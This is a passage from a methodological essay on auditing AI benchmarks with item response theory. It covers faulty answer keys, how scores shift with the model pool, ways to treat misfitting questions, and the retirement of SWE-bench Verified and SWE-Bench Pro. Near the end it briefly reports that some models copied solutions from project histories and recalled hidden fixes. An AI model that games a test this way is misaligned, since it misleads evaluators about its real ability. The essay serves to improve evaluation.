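Some evaluators remove closely related models before the analysis. Land and Bikel chose their 114 models so that no two had correctness vectors (their rows of the response matrix) that correlated at 0.8 or more, and the highest remaining correlation was 0.78. This removes near-copies but can leave more loosely related models. The correlation is also only a rough measure of relatedness, because even unrelated models tend to pass easy items and fail hard ones. On a Rasch benchmark whose item difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, two unrelated models of average ability would correlate at about 0.39. Correlating the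 models' residuals, as Q3 does for items, would be a more direct check.

### How many models, from how many developers?

Truong and colleagues tested how the set of models affects precision on GSM8K, using 90 models from 18 organisations. They put the models in random order ten times and measured precision among the 50 most suspicious questions as the number of models grew. Precision rose and varied less between orderings. It also rose when they added organisations, larger models or more recent ones.

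They recommend 60 to 80 models, including large ones, from at least ten organisations. Two of their own nine benchmarks have fewer than 60 models, AIR-Bench with 41 and ThaiExam with 40.

The direction of these results is plausible, but the experiments can't separate the effect of more diverse models from the effect of more models. Adding an organisation adds all its models, and raising the limit on size or release date also enlarges the pool. A cleaner comparison would hold the total at, say, 40 models and draw them from either four organisations or sixteen. The variation also shrinks partly because the samples overlap. Once a sample includes nearly all 90 models, the ten orderings contain nearly the same models and must give similar results.

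The advice also comes from a single benchmark of school arithmetic with many grading errors, and it is meant for deciding which questions a person should check first. Sixty to 80 models may be enough for that, since a false alarm wastes only a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Removing questions automatically requires more certainty. Even with 80 independent models, the confidence interval for a correlation of 0.2 includes zero.

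### Discrimination in a second sample of models

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* checked whether items that discriminate well in one group of models also do so in another. It randomly split its models in half, fitted a 2PL to each half, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first. It then calculated how much of that discrimination those items kept in the second half, averaged over ten random splits.

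| Benchmark | Discrimination kept, without priors | With priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

At 28% retention, an item whose discrimination is estimated without priors as 5 in the first half has an estimate of only 1.4 in the second. Most of this loss is predictable, because many of the highest estimates are too high by luck, and that luck doesn't carry over to new models. The errors become extreme in small pools, where an item is more likely to divide the models perfectly by chance and so have no finite discrimination estimate.

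A prior specifies which values are plausible before the fitting procedure uses the answers. The study used one prior for discrimination and one for the item's intercept, which sets its overall easiness. With these priors, an extreme estimate needs strong support from the data. The study found that most of the other estimates barely changed.

However, the higher percentages overstate the benefit, because a prior pulls the estimates in both halves towards the same values. This raises retention even if we understand the items no better. A prior strong enough to set every discrimination to 1 would give 100% retention, but the estimates would be useless.

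Predicting the scores of new models is a better test. The study chose items using 75% of its models, then used those items to estimate the full scores of the remaining 25%. For refusal strictness, estimates from 25 chosen items had a typical error of 0.047, compared with 0.062 for 25 random items. For contextual harm, the errors were 0.065 and 0.067. The item parameters therefore help predict other models' scores, but for some abilities they are barely better than choosing items at random.

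The log-normal prior on discrimination also makes wrong answer keys harder to find, because it rules out the negative values that would identify reversed items.

### Statistics that change with the pool

An item's correlations can fall even when the item has not changed. The table shows this for one sound 2PL item, with a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0, in three pools with normally distributed abilities.

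| Pool | Average ability | Standard deviation | Models that pass | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.61 |
| Newer models, equally varied | 2 | 1 | 93% | 0.38 |
| Recent frontier models | 2 | 0.5 | 97% | 0.16 |

The item is among the most useful on the test in the first pool, but in the third, an analyst with 50 models could not distinguish it from an item unrelated to ability. An analyst who used a fixed cutoff for the correlation would flag the item in one year and pass it in another.

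In principle, IRT describes an item independently of the pool of models, but only if the scale stays the same. If the analyst gives the frontier models an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, the item's difficulty becomes −4 and its discrimination 1. Both sets of parameters predict exactly the same answers. To compare them, the analyst has to link the scales, for example by including some of the same models in both pools.

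Even after linking, the difficulty of some items may have changed. An item becomes easier for newer models than its old difficulty predicts if it has entered the training data or tests a skill developers have since worked on. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* therefore warns that its short tests may not stay informative for future models. Truong and colleagues advise updating the item pool every quarter.

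New models can also reveal wrong answer keys on problems that older models could not solve. The older models are still worth keeping in the table, because the newest ones pass nearly everything on an easy benchmark, which leaves little variation to analyse.

### More information from the same models

An evaluator who can't find more models can ask each one the same question several times. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) does this and fits a Rasch model to the number of successes for each model on each question. Before fitting, it checks whether success rates are far enough from 0 and 1 to be informative, and how often results contradict the order of models and questions that the Rasch model implies. It accepts a rate of these contradictions, called inversions, of at most 0.3.

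Testing each model repeatedly removes the randomness within each model but adds no new models. Suppose models' true success rates on an item average 50%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

| Design | Total answers | Standard error of the item's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 models, one answer each | 50 | 7.1 points |
| 50 models, 20 answers each | 1,000 | 4.4 points |
| 1,000 independent models, one answer each | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

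The standard error can't fall below 4.2 points, no matter how many times the 50 models answer. BSDProbe's flags also depended more on which models were used than on how many answers each one gave.

Nonparametric statistics assume no particular curve or distribution of abilities, so they avoid some of the failures that Jiang and colleagues describe. But even without these assumptions, a correlation from 50 models has a wide confidence interval. Hardy and colleagues, in their work on bad benchmark items, note that many indices are efficient only when their assumptions hold, including a sufficient sample size. In their samples of 50 models, no statistic was consistently best.

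A third option is to record how much probability a model gives to the correct answer. Two models may both choose the right option, one with a probability of 0.95 and the other with 0.40, and right-or-wrong scoring treats them alike. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* calls its method fractional-response IRT. If q is the probability on the correct option and P is the 2PL's prediction, each answer contributes

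q log P + (1 − q) log(1 − P)

When q is 1 or 0, this is the ordinary log-likelihood of a right or wrong answer, so the same analysis can include models for which we have only right-or-wrong results.

One simulation started with 100 models scored right or wrong on 100 items. Adding 50 models scored with probabilities reduced the uncertainty in the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 models scored right or wrong. When the study instead started with 100 models scored with probabilities and added models scored right or wrong, the errors at first increased, because the method gives the noisier right-or-wrong scores equal weight.

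The size of the gain depends on how much less probabilities vary than right-or-wrong answers. Probabilities can't vary more than right-or-wrong answers with the same average, but the study chose the size of the difference for its simulation and did not estimate it from real models. It also assumed that the two averages are the same. That assumption can fail at temperature zero, where a model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 always chooses it and so has a success rate of 1.

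This difference appeared in real MMLU data. The study combined probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard with right-or-wrong results from HELM. The 22 models in both sources tended to get higher ability estimates from their HELM results. Converting the leaderboard probabilities into right-or-wrong answers, by taking the most likely option, brought average accuracy much closer to HELM's. The two sources also used different prompts, so the difference in scoring may not explain the whole gap.

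These probabilities are unavailable for many of the models that evaluators most want to include. Some companies don't release them, and a model that reasons before answering doesn't produce a single probability for the option right after the question.

The same data also have a problem that adding models would not fix. The combined table has 6,544 entries, yet 121 of the 270 questions in high-school mathematics have an estimated discrimination of zero, as do 58 of the 100 in college mathematics. Both sources scored the answer option immediately after the prompt, without written reasoning, so many models may have been guessing. The method also doesn't allow negative discriminations, so some of the zeros may hide questions that stronger models get wrong more often. To find out, an evaluator would have to let the models work through the problems and then check whether success rises or falls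 with ability.

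## How should misfitting questions count in the overall score?

Reviewers who know why a question misfits still have to decide how to count it. In the six-model example, item E has a wrong answer key, so only the three weakest models get the mark. The table shows the models' scores under four treatments of E.

| Treatment of E | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
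| Left as it is (out of 5) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Removed (out of 4) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Corrected (out of 5) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Given a weight of −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

With the wrong key for E, Models 3 and 4 tie. Removing E puts Model 4 one mark ahead. Correcting the key puts it two marks ahead, because E then counts as a question that Model 4 passed and Model 3 failed. Keeping the wrong key but giving E a weight of −1 gives every model its corrected score minus 1, so the ranking is the same as after correction.

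That equivalence holds only because the answer key is wrong. If E were a sound question about another skill, with the same pattern of answers, a negative weight would lower the weaker models' scores for answering correctly. How to count a misfitting question therefore depends on why it misfits, and right-or-wrong data is often not enough to determine that.

### Correcting the fault

Correcting a question keeps its subject in the test, so this is usually the best treatment for a repairable fault. It requires reviewers who can establish the right answer and evaluators who kept the models' full replies. If the answer key or grading program was wrong, evaluators can regrade the old replies without running any model again. If a question has two defensible answers, they can accept both. Rewording the question creates a new one, which every model has to answer.

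Evaluators face a similar choice with coding tasks. One task in SWE-bench Verified is to write a tool that reads type hints in Python code. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the task description never mentions. Many valid solutions fail for this reason alone, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Evaluators could rewrite the tests and run them on the existing solutions, or add the name to the description and let every model try again.

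Repairing a benchmark can substantially change how models rank. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before revision and the second-highest afterwards. Wrong answer keys and ambiguous wording alone are unlikely to explain this, because correcting the 88 questions with those faults can change a model's score by at most 8.8 percentage points. For R1 to climb so far, either the models' scores were very close together or the revision also fixed grading errors, which affect some models far more than others.

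Reviewers also bias the score if they check only the questions that models fail. Suppose a model passes 800 of 1,000 questions, but 50 of its failures are unfair and 30 of its passes are undeserved. Correcting both kinds of error gives a score of 82%, while correcting only the unfair failures gives 85%. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently, so it was well suited to finding tests that reject good solutions but likely to miss tests that accept bad ones.

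### Removing the question

Some questions are beyond repair, such as one that refers to a missing photograph. Removing them assumes that the remaining questions still cover what the benchmark is meant to measure. The effect on a score is easy to calculate. If evaluators remove m of n questions, then

change in score = (m / n) × (score on the remaining questions − score on the removed ones)

Leaving out m of a benchmark's n questions can't change a model's score by more than m/n. Epoch AI, for example, leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they don't run reliably on its computers. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, this changes a score by at most 3.2 points, which would happen if a model solved every other task and none of these. Leaving out the same tasks would have changed a published score for GPT-5 Mini from 59.9% to 59.8%.

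Removing a handful of scattered questions is therefore fairly harmless, but removing a few dozen from one topic changes the mix of skills the average measures, even if the overall score barely changes.

Questions that every model passes need no special treatment in the score if they are sound. Dropping 200 of them from a benchmark of 1,000 would lower a score of 95% to 93.8% and a score of 90% to 87.5%, but leave the ranking unchanged. These questions may also be the only ones that show when a new model has lost an old ability.

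### Reporting a second ability separately

A sound question that measures something different from the other questions, like the COBOL problem, should be kept as it is. It belongs in the headline score if that score describes a defined mix of work, such as a bank's, and in a separate score otherwise.

A separate score is worth publishing only if it is based on enough questions. If a model solves half of the COBOL problems it is given, a score from ten problems has a standard error of 16 percentage points, compared with 5 points for a hundred. Until someone writes more problems, the evaluator can list the results without calling them a measure of COBOL ability.

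Reporting separate scores doesn't always show how models' abilities differ, either. Hardy and colleagues point out in *AI Cartography* that under a bifactor structure, two models can have identical scores on every benchmark even though one has higher general ability and the other has more of the skills specific to each benchmark.

### Weighting questions and estimating ability

An evaluator can also keep every question and weight each one using a statistical model. Under the 2PL, the weights are the questions' discriminations. This method assumes that the questions measure a single ability and that the weights are estimated well. A weighted score also can't be read as the percentage of tasks the AI model completed.

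Hofmann and colleagues go further in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, replaces the average with an ability estimated from a 2PL and chooses each model's questions as the test proceeds. It starts from item parameters fitted to the results of 102 other language models. After each answer it updates the ability estimate and picks the unused question with the most information at that ability:

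information = a² × P × (1 − P)

P is the predicted chance of success. When P is 0.5, a question with a discrimination of 2 has an information value of 1, and one with a discrimination of 0.2 has a value of 0.01. The method will therefore almost never select the weak question.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on six language models during training, using six benchmarks and 61 to 94 saved versions of each model. They compared it with two scores based on random questions, a plain average and a 2PL ability estimate. Rank distance measures how far a model's rank on one benchmark is from its rank on another that tests the same capability. Fluctuation measures how much the score changes from one saved version to the next. Lower is better for both.

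| Method | Rank distance, 10 questions | Rank distance, 500 questions | Fluctuation, 10 questions | Fluctuation, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, random questions | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Ability, random questions | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Ability, adaptive questions | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

With 500 questions, rank distance improves only slightly, and nearly all of that improvement comes from replacing the average with an ability estimate. The smoother scores come from choosing questions adaptively. With only ten questions, both changes help a great deal.

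The method also avoids most faulty questions. In sessions of 100 MMLU questions, random selection included an average of 0.75 questions that an independent review had found mislabelled, while Fluid Benchmarking included 0.01. But it avoids them because their discrimination is low, so it doesn't distinguish them from a sound COBOL problem in a mathematics-heavy test, which would also have low discrimination. Its 2PL model allows only positive discriminations, so it would nearly remove item E rather than correct it.

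These results concern models in training, where developers want a steady signal from a small budget. Comparing finished frontier models is harder. Questions that none of the 102 calibration models passed all get the same maximum difficulty, so these estimates don't show which questions are hardest for a stronger new model. Hofmann and colleagues therefore advise refitting the item parameters regularly.

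### What happened to a real leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues compared the Open LLM Leaderboard's published ranking with a ranking by their estimate of general ability. The rank correlation was 0.86. Kendall's τ, which is based on pairs of models, was 0.66, so roughly one pair in six was in the opposite order in the two rankings.

The top of the table changed far more. Of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1% (from 4,287 submissions), only one was also in the top 1% by general ability, although about 90% stayed in the top tenth. At the other end, 64% of the bottom 1% stayed there. If both rankings came from normally distributed scores with this correlation, about half of the top 1% would have stayed in the top 1%. So something must affect the leading entries in particular.

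Hardy and colleagues conclude that the top positions are highly sensitive to noise in how the leaderboard works. That may be right, but their ability estimate uses each submission's size, type of tuning and contributor as well as its answers, so it is not a neutral standard. Merged models, for instance, had lower general ability on average (−0.65) after the other adjustments. If many of the top models were merges, this adjustment could have moved many of them down together. Someone would have to test the leading models on new tasks to see which ranking better predicts the results.

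### The dispute over sum scores

Psychologists have argued for years about whether to replace sum scores with estimated abilities. In 2020, Daniel McNeish and Melissa Wolf made a case for abandoning them. In their example of six cognitive tests, the sum correlated at 0.87 with scores from a one-factor model, which gives each test its own weight. Two people with the same sum had quite different factor scores.

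Widaman and Revelle reply in *Thinking thrice about sum scores* that this doesn't show the factor scores to be better. The loadings, and the weights that come from them, vary from sample to sample, so the difference between the two people's factor scores would also depend on who else the researchers tested.

Sijtsma and colleagues simulated answers from a 2PL model, which should have favored the estimated ability over the sum score, and checked which of the two correlated more strongly with the true ability. In many conditions the sum score did better in most samples, and where it did worse, the difference was small. When the items' curves departed from the logistic shape, the sum score was often well ahead. The 2PL's weights are optimal only if the analyst knows the items' true curves, which can't be learned from a small pool of AI models.

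Sijtsma and colleagues also draw on a theorem by Stout about very long tests with one dominant ability. As such a test gets longer, the sum score comes to rank test takers correctly even if some items have falling curves, provided that the average of all the curves rises steadily. A few wrong answer keys in a benchmark of several thousand questions may therefore have little effect on the ranking, although they still lower the scores of strong models.

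Weights also have less effect on longer tests. Suppose every pair of items correlates at 0.1, and an analyst gives the items weights whose standard deviation is half their mean. The weighted and unweighted totals then correlate at 0.93 on a six-item test and at 0.999 on a 1,000-item test. McNeish and Wolf's dispute with their critics concerns short tests. Within a long benchmark with one dominant ability, who is right makes little difference, except for models that are almost tied.

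The weights matter much more when a benchmark mixes abilities, because they then determine which ability counts most. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024) observe in *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy* that different methods of test construction often produce similar results. When they don't, the problem may be that nobody has spelled out a theory of the attribute being measured. They recommend IRT as preparation for using sum scores responsibly. For a benchmark, that would mean using IRT statistics to find and repair bad questions, then publishing an ordinary average. In *A model and its fit lie in the eye of the beholder*, Edelsbrunner (2022) also argues for keeping the sum score.

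### Should the questions fit the model, or the model the questions?

Followers of Georg Rasch would remove questions that don't fit his model, while other IRT researchers would choose a model with more parameters. Truong and Koyejo describe both positions.

The case for the Rasch model rests on specific objectivity, the property that a comparison between two test takers doesn't depend on the question used to compare them. If two AI models are one unit of ability apart, the stronger one's odds of success are 2.7 times the weaker one's on every question. Under the 2PL, the ratio is 7.4 on a question with a discrimination of 2 and 1.6 on one with a discrimination of 0.5. Rasch's followers conclude that questions with different discriminations don't measure the same thing and that a test shouldn't mix them. Their opponents answer that no real data fit any model perfectly, and that discarding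 questions with unusual discriminations throws away information that a 2PL could use.

The Rasch position is most convincing when test developers have a clear definition of the construct and can write new questions to replace the ones they drop. Many benchmark builders collect existing problems instead of writing their own. If they drop the problems that misfit, the test measures what the remaining ones have in common, which may not be what they set out to measure.

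Adding parameters is also risky, because a more flexible model can fit a fault in a question, as a 2PL fits item E by giving it negative discrimination. Truong and Koyejo use a Rasch-like model if tests show that it fits well enough, and a more complex one if not. Reviewers should repair faulty questions before choosing a model, because wrong answer keys would otherwise influence the choice.

### Deleting questions on statistics alone

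Skipping the review and deleting every question with a low item–rest correlation can remove a whole subject from the benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has 80 mathematics and 20 coding questions that test unrelated abilities. Questions on the same subject correlate at 0.2, and questions on different subjects don't correlate at all. The mathematics questions then have item–rest correlations of 0.42, and the coding questions 0.10. A cutoff of 0.2 would delete all the coding questions and none of the mathematics ones.

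The usual statistics would make this look like an improvement, since Cronbach's alpha rises from 0.94 to 0.95. But the ranking may now be wrong for anyone who cares about coding:

| | Mathematics | Coding | Average before deletion | Average after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70% | 90% | 74% | 70% |
| Model Y | 74% | 60% | 71% | 74% |

Deleting questions can also make unrelated questions appear to agree. Suppose 50 models answer 1,000 questions by tossing coins, and an analyst keeps the 100 questions with the highest item–rest correlations. By chance alone, those correlations average about 0.25, and the selected questions have an alpha of roughly 0.87, high enough to look like a reliable test. With a new set of coin-tossing models, alpha would fall to about zero. Analysts should therefore never treat the data they used to select questions as evidence that those questions measure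 one thing.

Correlations also depend on which models are in the pool, so a rule that automatically deletes or reweights questions can change an old model's score even though its answers are the same. A developer that submits many variants of one model also gains influence over which questions count.

Some evidence supports automatic selection. Fluid Benchmarking's scores predicted ranks on other benchmarks better than averages did. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a 4PL to 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks and used the results to select smaller sets. Rankings on those sets agreed better with human preferences. Agreement with human preferences is a useful outside check, but the study had only 12 models, so it estimated four parameters per question from 12 answers. Questions that predict human preference may also be poor measures of other things, such as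 knowledge of science.

Experts need to read only the flagged questions, so the cost of reviewing all 40,000 by hand isn't a reason to delete questions automatically. Truong and colleagues use expert review this way, and they accept that their method doesn't address content validity, meaning whether the questions cover the intended subject. An evaluator who can't pay for any review can leave the suspicious questions in and publish a second score without them. Anyone who does delete questions automatically should at least compare the number of questions per topic before and after, and check the selection on models from developers that played no part in choosing the questions.

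### Publishing the score both ways

Reviewers will sometimes disagree about a question or lack the expertise to settle it. Publishing scores with and without the disputed questions shows whether the disagreement affects the results. If 40 of 1,000 questions are in dispute, for example, each model would get one score on all 1,000 and another on the 960 undisputed ones.

| | Disputed questions passed | Other questions passed | Score with all 1,000 | Score without the 40 |
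|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30 of 40 | 780 of 960 | 81.0% | 81.3% |
| Model Y | 10 of 40 | 790 of 960 | 80.0% | 82.3% |

The order of X and Y depends on the disputed questions, so an accurate report would not rank one above the other. If another model scored 70% on both versions, it would still rank below them. Reporting both scores lets developers advertise whichever one favours them. Evaluators can limit this by choosing the headline version before they see the results.

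### Retiring the benchmark

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks it audited, out of 500, and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

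OpenAI audited tasks that o3 struggled with, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%, so further progress would increasingly have to come from the faulty tasks.

Some models did know details that the task descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter from a later release of the software, which the hidden tests required but the description did not. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce the original fix or exact details of some tasks from memory. Better tests would not have solved this problem, so retirement was more reasonable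 here than another round of repairs.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, and the best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents, with a human check, found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, and software engineers found 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

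*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* quotes a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Evaluators can't simply add points to make up for broken tasks, because the faults push scores in both directions. In SWE-Bench Pro, some broken tasks have tests so weak that incomplete solutions pass, while others reject correct work. If 200 tasks are broken, the sound ones make up 72.6% of the set, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least 56 broken tasks.

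Retiring a benchmark ends a series of comparable results, and a new benchmark needs an audit before anyone relies on it. Epoch AI has instead kept publishing results for SWE-bench Verified while labeling it "Flawed".

### From cause to treatment

| Cause of the misfit | Treatment | Results of older models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer key | Correct the key | Regrade stored answers |
| Grading error | Repair the grader | Regrade all stored replies, including those it accepted |
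| Two defensible answers | Accept both, or reword the question | Regrade; run the models again if the wording changed |
| Missing information or no correct answer | Remove, unless someone can restore the missing part | Recalculate without the question |
| Coding tests too strict or too weak | Rewrite the tests | Run the new tests on stored solutions |
| Sound question, different ability | Report separately; keep in the total if the total describes a defined mixture of work | Recalculate both scores |
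| Sound questions that reward opposite tendencies, such as refusing and answering | Publish two scores | Recalculate both scores |
| Some models saw the question in training | Replace with an equivalent new question | Run old and new models on the replacement |
| Sound question that nearly all models pass or fail | Keep | No change |
| Cause undecided | Publish scores with and without the question | Recalculate both scores |
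| Widespread faults or contamination that repairs can't remove | Retire the benchmark | Keep the old results under the old version, with a warning |

Any of these changes can make scores from different dates incomparable, so evaluators need rules for versions:

1. Give the benchmark a new version number whenever a change could affect a score, and record which questions changed, why, and on what evidence.
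2. Decide on the treatment before calculating which models gain from it.
3. Apply the change to every model. If a model's replies are lost and the model is no longer available, compare it with others only on the questions that did not change.
4. Keep weights and item parameters fixed within a version, so that adding a new model can't alter an old one's score.
5. Run several models on both the old and the new version before showing the two sets of results on one graph.

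Epoch AI's handling of SWE-bench Verified follows some of these rules. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the tools and computing environment it gives models, called the result version 2.0.0 and retested key models. Their scores rose significantly, so its main graph now leaves out all earlier results. Epoch AI also notes in its public log whether each later change should affect existing scores.

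Developers' own announcements have been less consistent. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489 but later models on all 500. By the formula for removed questions, leaving out 23 tasks can change a score by at most 4.6 points. That is small compared with most gaps between old and new models, but it is most of the six-point rise in the best score over the half-year before OpenAI retired the benchmark.
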